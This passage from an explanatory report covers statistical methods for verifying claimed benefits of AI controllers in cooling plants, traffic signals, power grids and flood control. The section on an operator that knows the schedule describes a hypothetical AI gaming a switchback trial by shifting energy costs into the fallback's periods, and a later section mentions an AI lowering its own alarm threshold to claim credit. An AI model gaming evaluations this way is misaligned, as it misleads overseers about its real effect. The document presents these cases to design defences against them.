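Those results date from 2022, and live evidence has grown slowly since. Rawat (2026) still relies on them as the case for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, and describes them as two field experiments "rather than a broad durable rollout". *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites Zhan and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that a learned controller achieved savings of 14 to 21 percent in a working data centre. That is encouraging, but *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) warns that the headline savings it collects from across the field are "not directly comparable".

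In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran two controllers for a month each on the heat pump of an occupied house in Indiana. After adjusting for weather, they found that the learning controller saved 20.9 percent compared with a constant thermostat setting, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.6 to 38.3 percent. The other controller, which plans ahead using a model of the house, saved 18.1 percent, with an interval from 4.4 to 30.9 percent. A month of data on each therefore can't show which is better. The learning controller also kept the house cooler and drew three complaints of discomfort, so part of its saving may have come from heating the house less. Before this trial, Mulayim and colleagues found only 43 days of published field tests of reinforcement learning in homes.

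Researchers often simulate the baseline when they have no measurements of it. *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024) says this probably inflates savings, and suggests that standards could require comparisons with measurements, or at least a confidence interval for the simulation. Operators can get these measurements by switching back to the old controller.

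### How many days are enough?

Suppose that an AI really saves 5 percent, and that random variation moves a day's energy use by about 8 percent (one standard deviation) after the analyst has adjusted for weather. The experimenter wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the saving, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if there is none. If the days are independent, the number needed under each controller is

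n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (8 ÷ 5)² ≈ 40.2

or 41 whole days. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. The trial lasts 82 days, provided the schedule gives each controller an equal share. For a true saving of 2.5 percent it would take four times as long, or most of a year. Halving the noise with a better weather adjustment would cut the requirement to about 11 days under each controller. Such an adjustment resembles the baseline models used for before-and-after comparisons, but here its errors are less dangerous because the coin spreads them over both controllers.

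The longer carryover lasts, the more days a burn-in adds to the experiment. Dropping two hours in 24 adds about three days per controller if every hour's noise is independent, and less if the noise mostly affects whole days. If carryover lasts a full day, daily switching leaves few days free of it. The experimenter could use two-day blocks and discard the first day of each, but collecting 82 usable days would then take 164 days. Keeping the first day whenever the coin picks the same controller as in the previous block could reduce that to about 110.

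Longer blocks require a longer test when neighbouring days resemble each other. With week-long blocks and a correlation of 0.5 between the noise on any two days of the same week, the same test needs about 23 weeks under each controller, or 46 in all.

Each controller ran for roughly 45 days per site in the chiller trials. If the daily noise was also 8 percent and the days were independent, each saving would have a 95 percent margin of error of about 3.3 percentage points, and both savings would be clearly above zero. Readers could check these two assumptions if Luo and colleagues published the daily figures.

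### An operator that knows the schedule

An AI operator could make a switchback test show a false saving by moving costs into the periods when it is off. This is a hypothetical risk, not a documented case.

Take a plant with a tank of chilled water. Both controllers need 100 units of energy a day, so the true saving is zero. The fallback always leaves the tank cold at midnight, whereas the AI can let it warm up, which saves 6 units today and costs 6 units on the next day that ends with a cold tank. An AI that does this before handing over uses 94 units, and the fallback uses 106 the next day. The apparent saving depends on the schedule and on the burn-in:

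| Schedule and analysis | AI days | Fallback days | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict alternation, all days | 94 | 106 | 11.3% |
| Coin tosses the AI knows in advance, all days | 97 | 103 | 5.8% |
| The same, only days after a day under the same controller | 97 | 100 | 3.0% |
| Secret coin tosses, all days | 97 | 103 | 5.8% |
| The same, only days after a day under the same controller | 100 | 100 | 0% |

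*Average units of energy per day. With secret tosses, the AI lets the tank warm up every night.*

Keeping the schedule secret and using a burn-in together remove the false saving in this example, because an AI that can't predict its off days has to cool the tank back down itself on the days that count. With secrecy alone, the AI can let the tank warm up every night and leave the fallback to cool it about half the time. With the burn-in alone, an AI that knows the schedule can wait to do this until the last day before a handover. Strict alternation can't use a day-long burn-in, because the controller changes every day.

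An AI can produce this false saving without intending to deceive, because a controller that learns only from the hours it controls has no data on the extra energy the fallback uses afterward. Luo and colleagues trained BCOOLER only on data from its own periods, for the good reason that the rules kept repeating the same settings and so produced little useful data. This isn't evidence that BCOOLER shifted any energy use into the fallback's hours. Their comparison at equal cooling load would also have removed much of this false saving, because recooling the tank moves the fallback's hours into a higher load bin.

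A verifier could keep the schedule secret and release each assignment only at the handover. Independent coin tosses are best for this, because a schedule that guarantees seven AI days in every fourteen becomes predictable towards the end. Once the AI has run for seven days, it must be off for the rest. Secrecy also helps when a deployer wants to reward an AI for honest forecasts.

The verifier can also measure the state of the plant at each handover and count the resources needed to restore it as part of the AI's consumption. In the example, a thermometer in the tank would add 6 units to the AI's consumption and remove the false saving under every schedule. Batteries and reservoirs are similarly easy to check, but worn bearings and postponed maintenance are much harder to quantify. Longer blocks reduce the effect of anything the checks miss. If the AI were switched on and off in alternate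 weeks, the tank trick, if undetected, would create a false saving of only 1.7 percent, though the trial might then take most of a year.

Liu and Zhong's test for anticipation can detect leaks of the schedule. It checks whether outcomes depend on assignments that haven't happened yet, as when a rider declines a fare because a lower one has been announced. For a cooling plant, the verifier would compare AI days that come before an off day with AI days that come before another AI day. In the example with a leaked schedule, the plant uses 94 units on the first kind of day and 100 on the second. The test would not detect an AI that let the tank warm up every night, so the verifier would still need the burn-in or the thermometer.

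### When switching off is unsafe

Operators of some systems can't safely switch the AI off on random days. If dispatchers have lost practice, or the old software no longer matches the network, a day without the AI could cause the failure it was meant to prevent. The handover itself may also be dangerous. BCOOLER reduced this risk by adjusting the targets of a trusted controller instead of running the equipment directly. When BCOOLER was off, the controller went back to its usual targets.

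A deployer can also restrict switching to mild conditions, but the result applies only to those conditions. A trial of BCOOLER limited to cool days at low load would have overstated its saving for the whole year. If switching the AI off completely is too risky even in mild conditions, the deployer could alternate between the AI's normal range of settings and a narrower range that engineers consider safe. This would measure only the benefit of the wider range, which may be a small part of what the AI contributes.

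Staff must be able to end any period early, but the analyst should still count the whole period under the controller assigned by the coin flip. Suppose operators take over from the AI whenever a storm approaches. If the analyst counts those hours under the fallback, the fallback's results will include the worst weather, and the AI will appear to save money because it was off during storms. Counting whole periods as assigned prevents this bias, although frequent takeovers will still make the two controllers harder to compare.

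Regular off periods also keep the fallback usable. A deployer that can't let its fallback run for one mild afternoon may not have a working one, and the overseer should know that regardless of the savings.

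## Comparing sites when the AI cannot be switched off

A deployer that can't safely return to its fallback controller may still have sites without the AI. A city with 900 sets of traffic lights can let the AI time 100 and compare them with the rest, and a water company can compare the district where the AI runs the pumps with districts still waiting for it. The untreated sites help to estimate Y(0), the outcome without the AI. They share the treated sites' weather, holidays and economy, so the analyst relies less on modelling these factors than in a single-site weather adjustment. The weakness is that somebody chose which sites would get the AI, often because of how they were performing.

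### What Google and Boston reported

Google's Green Light programme uses movement data from phones to work out how a junction's lights are timed. It then recommends small changes, such as moving five seconds of green from one direction to another. City engineers decide whether to apply them, and Google measures the results. The changes are easy to reverse, so a city could run on-off trials, but Google's headline figures come from comparing the same junctions before and after the changes.

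Matias (2023), in *Project Green Light's work to reduce urban emissions using AI*, reported "a potential for up to 30% reduction in stops" and up to 10 percent lower emissions at junctions. According to a footnote, Google compared traffic before and after its changes and calculated the emissions with a government model, treating all traffic as a single type of fuel-burning vehicle. The footnote describes the data as averages from coordinated junctions, so readers can't tell whether 30 percent is the best single result or the average for the best kind of site. In 2024 the City of Boston reported the "up to 10%" figure as a "10% average reduction" across participating cities.

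Boston reported smaller improvements as the programme grew. The city first announced that stop-and-go traffic had fallen by more than 50 percent at pilot junctions, when it had applied four recommendations in three locations (Andrews, 2024, *Boston uses AI to reduce stop-go traffic by 50 percent*). By May 2025 it had retimed 114 junctions. The City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* gave average reductions of 13.5 percent in delay and 20 percent in unnecessary stops at newly retimed junctions.

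Jascha Franklin-Hodge, Boston's former chief of streets, later gave a fuller account in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light*. The city had applied recommendations at more than a quarter of its 900 signalised junctions, and delay at those junctions had fallen by 13 percent on average. It had reversed the changes at about a third of locations because they didn't help or made things worse.

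It is unclear whether the 13 percent includes the reversed changes. If it covers only the changes the city kept, it overstates what the recommendations achieve. Even if retiming had no effect, measured delay at each junction might vary randomly between measurements, with a standard deviation of 10 percent. If the city then kept the best two-thirds of its changes, those junctions would still show an average improvement of about 5.5 percent.

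Franklin-Hodge also wrote that some of the improvements came from finding broken vehicle detectors and misconfigured signal plans. Drivers benefit when these faults are fixed, but a maintenance inspection might have found them without AI.

Henry Liu, a University of Michigan engineer who is developing a similar tool, puts little trust even in his own results. His tool cut the time spent at junctions in Birmingham, Michigan, by up to 20 percent and stops by up to 30 percent. "It's all dependent on the baseline you're comparing to," he said in Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* He explained that the town's lights had run on timetables based on old car counts. Most of Google's first 70 junctions also lacked adaptive signals. Google had chosen them to avoid complications such as trams, bus lanes and busy pedestrian crossings, so the results may not apply elsewhere.

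Boston brought in the traffic-data company INRIX to evaluate the changes, but the City of Boston's *Project Green Light* page lists Google and the city's own traffic centre as partners in the evaluation. The 2025 announcement mentions no comparison junctions. Google's researchers have published a method for coordinating pairs of traffic lights. Their field test in Jakarta was also a before-and-after comparison (Haddad, Tur and colleagues, 2024, *Quantitative Approach for Coordination, at Scale, of Signalized Intersection Pairs*).

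### Subtracting what happened elsewhere

Chandler, Arizona, turned on a new signal system in November 2020, when the pandemic had changed how much people drove. *A Causal Inference Approach to Eliminate the Impacts of Interfering Factors* (Ma, Karimpour and Wu, 2023) matches periods under the new system to earlier periods with similar traffic counts. Matching corrects for traffic volume, but not for changes that don't show up in the counts, such as a new speed limit.

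A *difference-in-differences* estimate can remove any change that affects all junctions equally, even if nobody has measured its cause. It needs the average outcome for a treated group and a comparison group, before and after the AI arrives:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

If delay falls by 12 seconds at the treated junctions and by 4 at the others, the estimated effect is −8 seconds. The subtraction removes any constant difference between the groups, so they can start at different levels. But the estimate relies on *parallel trends*, the assumption that without the AI both groups would have changed by the same amount. Whether this assumption holds can depend on the units. If delay at every junction would have fallen by 10 percent without the AI, a 60-second delay would have fallen by 6 seconds and a 50-second delay by 5, so the trends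 would be parallel in percentages but not in seconds.

The analyst cannot observe what the treated group would have done without the AI, but can run the same calculation on two earlier periods, when no junction had it. A result far from zero means the groups were already diverging, while a result near zero is reassuring only if its margin of error is small.

Signal timings at the comparison junctions may also have changed. *Systematic Data Driven Detection of Unintentional Changes in Traffic Light Plans* (Rottenstreich, Karliner and colleagues, 2024) tracked more than 9,900 junctions in ten cities for over 40 days and found that many changes to signal cycles increased delay. Comparing the AI with junctions that a city had just retimed badly would overstate the AI's benefit. Whether to exclude retimed junctions depends on the counterfactual. Boston made 81 conventional retimings in the fiscal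 year of its 2025 announcement, and these belong in a comparison with the city's usual practice but not in one with leaving the lights alone. Several of the researchers also worked on Green Light, and the study shows that Google can measure delay at thousands of junctions it hasn't retimed. Google could therefore publish a difference-in-differences estimate without installing any sensors.

### The worst junctions improve anyway

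Suppose a city gives the AI its worst junctions, where delay averages 60 seconds. Some are always bad, while others have had roadworks or an unlucky month and would have improved without help. This is *regression to the mean*: a group picked for an extreme measurement tends to be closer to average the next time. These figures are invented:

| Junctions | Before | After | Change | Estimated effect of the AI |
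|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, chosen as the worst | 60 | 48 | −12 | |
| All untreated | 50 | 46 | −4 | −8 |
| Untreated but equally bad | 60 | 53 | −7 | −5 |

*Average delay in seconds.*

The AI's estimated benefit is 8 seconds in the ordinary comparison and 5 seconds in the comparison with equally bad junctions. Of the 12-second drop, 4 seconds came from a citywide improvement, 3 from regression to the mean and 5 from the AI.

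Checking earlier trends can reveal the problem, because delay at the treated junctions would have risen just before the city chose them. The city could also choose junctions using March's data and measure them again in April, before retiming. If the chance increase had passed by then, their delay would average 57 seconds. Delay would then fall by 9 seconds to 48 after retiming, and subtracting the citywide fall of 4 seconds leaves the correct effect of 5.

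Matching on one bad measurement works only if both groups measured badly for similar reasons. If the untreated junctions are normally quiet ones that were measured in an unusually bad month, they will recover more than the treated ones would have without the AI, and the estimate of the AI's benefit will be too low.

Google's selection is less crude than in this example because it picks junctions by the expected benefit of a change, according to Google Research's *Green Light*. That benefit can be small even where delays are long, if no better timing is available. The Massachusetts Municipal Association says Google collects four to six weeks of data before making a recommendation. This reduces the effect of a single bad day, but not of roadworks that last the whole period. If Google also uses those weeks as the "before" period, it may count some natural recovery as a benefit. INRIX's *How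 to Run a Defensible Before-and-After Signal Timing Study* recommends comparing equivalent periods, which helps with seasonal differences but doesn't remove this bias.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) reports that an AI controller cut time in traffic by about 30 percent at the busiest junction in Marin County. That figure is the change observed at one junction. If the junction is the busiest every year, regression to the mean is probably small, but a verifier would need earlier records to check whether it is.

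### When the queue moves next door

All these comparisons assume that treating one site does not affect the others. Franklin-Hodge warned that this assumption can fail in Boston because Green Light doesn't analyse whole corridors or networks. A change that helps one junction can push its queue to another with less room, and the cars waiting there may block the crossing.

Suppose delay at a treated junction falls from 60 to 52 seconds, but its queue moves to the comparison junction, where delay rises from 50 to 54. Difference-in-differences gives a 12-second benefit (−8 − 4 = −12) because it counts the added delay at the comparison junction as part of the improvement. If both junctions carry the same traffic and nothing else has changed, drivers save 8 seconds at one and lose 4 at the other, so the real benefit averages only 2 seconds per driver. The method can also understate the benefit,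 when smoother traffic from a treated junction reduces delay at nearby comparison junctions.

To reduce this *spillover*, the analyst can choose distant comparison junctions, or treat whole districts and measure total travel time within them, though treating districts leaves fewer units to compare. The analyst can also check for spillover by comparing nearby untreated junctions with distant ones. If delay rises only at the nearby ones, the queues have probably moved there.

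Distance between sites may not be enough to keep a comparison valid once drivers change their routes. *A Performative Control Approach to Day-to-Day Traffic Signal Retiming* (2026) simulates 39 junctions in downtown Denver, 28 of them under the retiming system, with drivers rerouting and travel demand shifting over 60 days. The other 11 junctions would make a poor comparison group because the same drivers use them. The simulation avoids this problem by running the whole network separately under each control method, which no real city can do. Google's impact report arrives two weeks after a change, perhaps before drivers have settled into new habits.

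### Building a comparison from several cities

When an AI controls all of a city's lights, or dispatches all of a utility's power plants as NextEra's does, there is no untreated part to compare. *Synthetic control* compares the whole city or utility with a weighted average of others that don't have the AI. It needs a long record of the outcome at every site. The analyst chooses weights that are not negative and add up to 1, so that the average follows the treated site's outcome as closely as possible before the AI is introduced. The estimated effect is the treated site's outcome minus the weighted average afterwards.

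In this invented example, equal weights on two cities reproduce the treated city's first three quarters exactly:

| Quarter | City with the AI | City A | City B | Half A, half B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| 2 | 54 | 44 | 64 | 54 |
| 3 | 52 | 46 | 58 | 52 |
| 4 (AI running) | 48 | 45 | 61 | 53 |

*Average delay in seconds.*

The estimated effect in the fourth quarter is 48 − 53, or −5 seconds. City A alone would have been a bad comparison because its delay rose in the third quarter while the treated city's fell.

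The method assumes that the blend would have stayed close to the treated city without the AI. Three quarters of data are far too few to support that assumption, and with enough cities to choose from, a blend can match a short record by coincidence. The analyst can test the assumption by choosing the weights without data from the last year before the AI was introduced, then checking whether the blend predicts that year's delays. The method also cannot help with a city whose delays are worse than every other city's, since no average of the others can reach its level.

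The analyst can also run a placebo check by pretending that each untreated city got the AI, building a blend for it from the other untreated cities, and recording the gap. If there are 19 untreated cities and several show gaps of 5 seconds or more, the treated city's 5-second gap could easily be chance. If the treated city's gap is the largest of the 20, chance alone would produce that result about one time in 20, provided each city was equally likely to have the largest gap.

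### Drawing lots for the order

Most deployers install an AI at a few sites at a time, and they can turn this into an experiment, called a *randomised staggered rollout*, by choosing the order at random. The deployer needs a list of sites due to get the AI and measurements from all of them throughout the rollout. With 40 junctions and a new group of 10 each quarter, the deployer compares 10 junctions that have the AI with 30 still waiting in the first quarter, 20 with 20 in the second, and 30 with 10 in the third. The estimated effect is the average of these differences, and no site has to switch the AI off.

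The lottery gives every junction on the list an equal chance of going first, so regression to the mean does not favour either group. Before the first installation, the groups should differ only by chance. The estimate still depends on installed sites not affecting waiting ones, and on staff maintaining the waiting sites as usual. Later, the analyst can test whether waiting sites begin to change shortly before their turn.

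Analysts should compare sites that get the AI only with sites still waiting for it. Suppose the AI cuts delay at a junction by 2 seconds at first and by 6 once engineers have refined it. If a second junction gets the AI while the first junction's saving is growing from 2 seconds to 6, delay falls by 2 seconds at the second junction and by another 4 at the first. Using the first junction as the comparison gives −2 − (−4) = 2, so the AI appears to add 2 seconds of delay even though it reduced delay at both junctions. Standard regressions on data from staggered rollouts can include this comparison without the analyst noticing.

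Boston has in effect staggered its rollout already, though its announcements don't mention a random order. Vancouver still has time to randomize its own. Its pilot began in July 2026 and runs until the end of 2027, with Google measuring the results, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program*. The city's engineers could first approve a batch of recommendations, then randomly choose which to apply now and which to apply in six months. As in a switchback, the analyst should count each junction under the group it was assigned to, even if engineers later reverse the change.

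### LaLonde's test

In the 1970s an American job-training programme, National Supported Work, assigned places to qualified applicants by lottery. The trial found that the programme raised women's annual earnings by $851 and men's by $886. LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, set aside the lottery's control group and estimated the effects again using people from national surveys, as an economist without a trial would have done. Depending on the comparison group, simple difference-in-differences estimates ranged from a gain of $2,126 to a gain of $3,578 for women, and from a loss of $1,637 to a gain of $1,714 for men.

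One likely reason is regression to the mean. The women's earnings had fallen by more than half in the year before they entered the programme, and people who seek training after a run of bad luck often recover without it. One comparison group, women on welfare who weren't working in 1976, looked almost ideal. They had earned $937 in 1975, compared with $895 for the trainees, and LaLonde found that they passed the same checks as the real control group. But by 1979 their earnings had risen by only $665, while the real control group's had risen by $2,942. Estimates based on this comparison group were about $2,100 too high.

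Later economists disputed how far this failure extended. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) recounts that Dehejia and Wahba came close to the trial's result in 1999 by using only men with two years of earlier earnings on record and comparing them with similar men from the surveys. Smith and Todd then found that modern methods still failed on LaLonde's original sample of men.

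Imbens and Xu applied ten methods to data on the men Dehejia and Wahba had studied. The methods largely agreed once Imbens and Xu dropped people with no close counterpart in the other group, and with comparison men from one survey, the estimates were also close to the trial's. Imbens and Xu then used the same methods to estimate the programme's effect on earnings in 1975, before the training. The true effect is zero, but every method showed a large loss, even with comparison men from that survey. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence, since they may all be using the same unsuitable comparison group. Smith (2000), an economist who reviewed the field, thought researchers had worried too much about choosing an estimator and too little about the quality of their data.

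Infrastructure analysts have better data than LaLonde did, because meters often provide years of earlier measurements, while he had a single year of earnings. Imbens and Xu found that a study of lottery winners that had six years of earlier earnings easily passed its placebo tests. They consider such estimates most credible when researchers understand and have measured what determined who was treated. If an AI selects junctions by a score, it can save that score, and an analyst could compare junctions just above the cut-off with those just below it.

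The engineers' decisions are harder to reconstruct. Manchester's transport authority told Scientific American that engineers often ignored Green Light's advice because they had timed the lights to favour buses or keep traffic out of residential areas. Unless engineers record those reasons, an analyst may mistake the junctions where they rejected the advice for a fair comparison group.

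## Checking claims that a rare disaster was prevented

Comparisons between days or between sites estimate an average effect, which can't show whether an AI operator prevented a particular blackout. Suppose a power line overloads in a heatwave, the AI reroutes the current and the power stays on. The deployer reports a prevented blackout, but most overloads end without one whoever is in charge. To believe the claim, an overseer needs evidence about what the fallback controller would have done in the same situation and whether a blackout would have followed.

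### Waiting for failures

An overseer might settle for the weaker claim that the AI makes failures rarer in general. Even that takes a very long time to confirm. Suppose a system fails once in 10 years under the fallback and once in 20 under the AI. If the experimenter again wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and failures are independent, the number of years needed under each controller is

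n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 + 0.05) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 470

These are *system-years*, so ten systems observed for one year count as ten. A utility with 20 similar districts, half of them under the AI, would need 47 years, during which it should expect about 47 failures under the fallback and 24 under the AI. Long before then, the deployer would have replaced the AI several times, and the record would cover several different products. An industry with 940 similar systems could in principle finish in a year, but one storm can bring down many networks at once, so their failures aren't independent and more system-years would be needed.

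When failures are rare, a clean record is weak evidence that the AI prevented one. A system that fails once a decade on average has a 37 percent chance of getting through a decade without a failure. If the AI had halved the failure rate, the chance would be 61 percent, only about 1.6 times as high. Rejecting the old rate at the usual 5 percent level takes about 30 system-years without a failure. Even if the AI had halved the rate, the chance of such a run would be only 22 percent.

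Deployers can get a faster answer by counting near misses, such as hours when a line carries more than 95 percent of its rated load. If near misses are 20 times as common as failures and the AI halves them too, 24 system-years under each controller are enough. This works only if a drop in near misses comes with a similar drop in failures. An AI that holds every line at 94 percent all day records no near misses, yet it leaves less spare capacity for unexpected events than a controller that usually runs its lines lower and occasionally reaches 96 percent. Past records can show that near misses used to predict failures, but those records come from the old controller, and the AI may have changed the relationship. This risk is greater if the deployer has trained or rewarded the AI to reduce near misses.

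### How many rescues were real?

Suppose a coin toss decides whether the AI or the fallback controller handles each alarm. Engineers might accept this for mild alarms, but they are unlikely to accept it during a serious emergency. In this hypothetical trial, 10 percent of alarms end in an outage under the fallback and 4 percent under the AI. About 280 alarms under each controller would be enough to detect a difference of that size. The AI has 6 fewer outages per 100 alarms than the fallback, but it could claim to have prevented an outage in all 96 that end safely.

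To see how many of those claims are true, sort 100 alarms by what would have happened under each controller. The trial reveals that 10 would end in an outage under the fallback and 4 under the AI. It can't reveal how far the 10 and the 4 overlap, because each alarm goes to only one controller. These are the two extremes:

| Outcome of the alarm | If the AI never causes an outage | If the AI caused all 4 of its outages |
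|---|---|---|
| Safe under either controller | 90 | 86 |
| Outage under the fallback only (a real rescue) | 6 | 10 |
| Outage under the AI only | 0 | 4 |
| Outage under either controller | 4 | 0 |

The AI system therefore averted an outage in between 6 and 10 of the 96 cases that ended safely, or about 6 to 10 percent. In the rest, there would have been no outage under the fallback either.

The computer scientists Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived general limits of this kind. They define the *probability of necessity* as the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without the supposed cause, given that both did occur. With randomised alarms and the figures above, their limits are:

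- lower: [P(safe under AI) − P(safe under fallback)] ÷ P(safe under AI) = (0.96 − 0.90) ÷ 0.96 = 6.25%
- upper: P(outage under fallback) ÷ P(safe under AI) = 0.10 ÷ 0.96 = 10.4%

A longer trial would measure the 10 percent and the 4 percent more precisely but would not close the gap between the limits. Tian and Pearl proved that tightening the limits requires further assumptions. One such assumption is that the AI never causes an outage that the fallback would have avoided, in which case the lower limit is the exact value. Engineers have reason to doubt this, since rerouting power away from one line can overload another.

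Tian and Pearl also discuss a rule that courts have often used, under which an exposure more likely than not caused an injury if it more than doubled the risk of that injury. By that standard, the AI would have to more than double the chance of a safe ending, which is impossible when the fallback succeeds 90 percent of the time. For a typical alarm, "the AI probably prevented an outage" can be true only if the fallback fails in roughly half or more of such alarms.

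Better records can justify a stronger claim about some alarms. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) narrowed the limits by using measurements of the circumstances. Suppose 20 of the 100 alarms come during storms, and in those the fallback would have 9 outages and the AI 1. Then 8 or 9 of the AI's 19 safe endings in storms were real rescues, or 42 to 47 percent. In the 80 calm-weather alarms, the fallback would have 1 outage and the AI 3, so the AI prevents at most one outage and causes at least two. Over all 100 alarms, the number of rescues is now between 8 and 10. The deployer also learns that it should probably leave calm-weather alarms to the fallback. According to *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026), partial knowledge of what causes what can narrow the limits further.

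Records of what happened place no limits on the probability of necessity without a trial or some other sound estimate of the AI's average effect, as Tian and Pearl showed. If a log shows 96 alarms that ended safely under the AI, the AI could have prevented 96 disasters or none.

An AI that sets its own alarm threshold can lower it and take credit for more harmless events. An AI may also cause some of the emergencies it resolves by running the network closer to its limits between alarms, and a comparison that begins at the alarm will miss this. A verifier should therefore define an alarm in advance and count how many alarms occur under each controller.

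### Replaying the alarm

Engineers can learn more about an individual event by simulating it. When the alarm sounds, the control system saves the state of the network, including the load on every line, the generators in use and the repairs in progress. An engineer later loads that state into the simulator and runs the event with the fallback in control. Some details are unknowable, such as how quickly a dispatcher would have reacted or whether a hot transformer would have tripped, so the engineer repeats the run perhaps 1,000 times with different values for them.

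If 300 of the 1,000 runs end in an outage, the deployer can report a 30 percent chance that the AI prevented one. It should also report how large the outages were, because 250 of them might have cut off a few streets and the other 50 a whole city. Whatever is known about the evening must stay the same in every run. If the storm turned away at six o'clock, for example, it must turn away at six in every run. Drawing new weather for each run would estimate how dangerous such evenings are in general, which is useful for planning but isn't the chance that the AI prevented an outage on this particular evening.

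The result depends on the simulator, so engineers need to test it on alarms that the fallback handled, before the AI was installed or during the off periods of a randomised trial. They replay each alarm without using its outcome, then compare the simulator's predictions with what happened. If the simulator gives an average outage risk of 30 percent for 100 such alarms and only 12 ended in an outage, it overestimates the danger and will also overestimate how many outages the AI prevented. Because outages are rare, engineers should also compare quantities that every alarm produces, such as the peak load on each line and the time taken to recover.

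A simulator can pass these tests and still be wrong about the worst emergencies, which put equipment under strain that nobody has recorded. It is also hard to find out what human dispatchers would have done. A deployer could give them the saved state in a training simulator without telling them how the evening ended, but they would know it was a drill and might act differently. A deployer that controls the simulator can also adjust it until the fallback fails, so the verifier needs access to the simulator.

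*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) attaches a statistical guarantee to a replay. In the experiment, an AI agent receives a plain-language request from the operator of a 5G wireless network, configures a base station to match, and reports the resulting speeds and delays. The method estimates what the report would have contained if the operator had made a different request. It infers the hidden radio conditions from what the network actually did, then tries the other request under those conditions in a simplified simulator. This cut the average error by almost half for data speeds and by a third for delays, compared with running the full network on the new request without the original conditions.

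Any single replay can be wrong, so the method produces a set of candidate reports. The researchers used 150 cases with known answers to tune the rules for keeping a candidate and for stopping the search. This tuning, called *conformal calibration*, keeps the share of sets with no adequate report below a chosen limit, such as 10 percent, with high confidence. On 150 other cases, the share of such sets closely followed the chosen limit.

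Farzaneh and colleagues knew the correct answers only because their "real" network was a software emulator, which they could rerun with the same random numbers. Nobody can rerun an evening on a real grid. The guarantee also applies only on average, over cases like those used for calibration, and few cases resemble a once-a-decade emergency. A set that contains both a report of a blackout and a report of a quiet evening can satisfy the guarantee, because it is sure to include the truth, but it doesn't help the overseer decide. The researchers suggest treating a large and varied set as a sign that the estimate is unreliable, which a single confident report would not reveal.

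### What logs can show

A cheaper method is *shadow running*, in which the fallback receives the same live data as the AI and records the commands it would give, without carrying them out. Santee Cooper could test its weather forecasts this way because a forecast doesn't change the weather, but a controller changes the state of the grid. If the AI reroutes power at 14:00, the fallback receives data from a healthy grid at 14:05 and recommends no action. A careless reader of the log might conclude that the fallback would have done nothing in the emergency.

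The shadow log is therefore most reliable until the AI and the fallback controller first disagree. If the fallback would have given the same commands throughout the event, the AI made no difference and its claim is false. This check needs no simulator and could eliminate many claims. If the controllers do disagree, the engineer can start the replay from that moment.

Analysts can sometimes estimate the fallback's results from the AI's logs alone, a method called *off-policy estimation*. Suppose the AI handles 1,000 alarms. At each one, it randomly chooses either to reroute power, with 80 percent probability, or to start a reserve generator, with 20 percent. The 800 reroutings lead to 20 outages, and the 200 generator starts also lead to 20. If the fallback would always have started the generator, those 200 alarms are a fair sample of its results. Its estimated outage rate is therefore 10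 percent, compared with the AI's 4 percent (40 outages in 1,000 alarms). If the fallback would also have varied its actions, the analyst weights each alarm by the fallback's probability of taking the logged action divided by the AI's probability of taking it.

The method fails when the fallback would have done something the AI never does. If the old procedure was to wait ten minutes for a dispatcher and the AI never waits, the analyst would have to divide by the AI's probability of waiting, which is zero. However many alarms the logs cover, they contain no information about what happens after waiting. A model can fill the gap, but the estimate then depends on the model's accuracy. Many controllers always choose the same action in the same situation, so their logs never show the results of the alternatives.

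Even without such gaps, long emergencies make the estimate less reliable because the weights for each decision are multiplied together. An hour with a decision every five minutes has 12 decisions. If the fallback was twice as likely as the AI to make each of them, the event gets a weight of 2¹², or 4,096, and can dominate the estimate. Deployers can have the AI choose at random among actions that engineers consider equally safe and record the probabilities, which makes the logs more informative about those actions but not about the ones engineers ruled out.

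### Flood damages prevented

The US Army Corps of Engineers, which built many of the country's dams and levees, has published claims about disasters that didn't happen for decades. A congressional report on the 1984 budget told it to report every year on floods and flood damage, and its reports include the damage its projects prevented. Comiskey (2005), in *Overview of Flood Damages Prevented by U.S. Army Corps of Engineers*, set out the calculation:

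1. Engineers record how high the river rose at a gauge.
2. They calculate how high it would have risen without the dam or levee.
3. They look up the damage at both heights on a *stage-damage curve*, which relates the river's height to the cost of flooding along that stretch.
4. They subtract the actual height's damage from the other.

A series of storms hit western Washington in December 2025. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers estimates that dam operations and its emergency work helped prevent $8.7 billion of damage, including $7.8 billion along the Green River below Howard A. Hanson Dam, according to *USACE dams reduced flood risk during December 2025 storms* (Velasco, 2026). The dam lowered the river's peak by more than five feet. Engineers modelled the counterfactual as the water passing straight through the reservoir, which one of them called "a totally hypothetical scenario".

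The physical part of this estimate is stronger than most claims about rare disasters, because engineers can measure the water entering a reservoir and understand well how it would travel downstream. But the estimate compares having a dam with having no dam, so it combines the benefit of the structure with the benefit of the people operating its gates. If an AI took over the gates, its deployer could quote the $7.8 billion, even though the fallback of the present water managers following their manuals would have prevented all or most of that damage.

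The figure also depends on the weather. The Corps' Tulsa district reported preventing $2.6 billion of damage in 2025, compared with $8.6 billion in 2019 after adjusting for inflation. More rain fell in the spring of 2025, but *The Flood That Wasn't* (Parrish, 2026) explains that it was more spread out over time, which let managers empty reservoirs between storms. They followed the same manuals in both years, and the larger benefit in 2019 reflects a more dangerous flood. An overseer could therefore learn little about the managers' skill from the figure.

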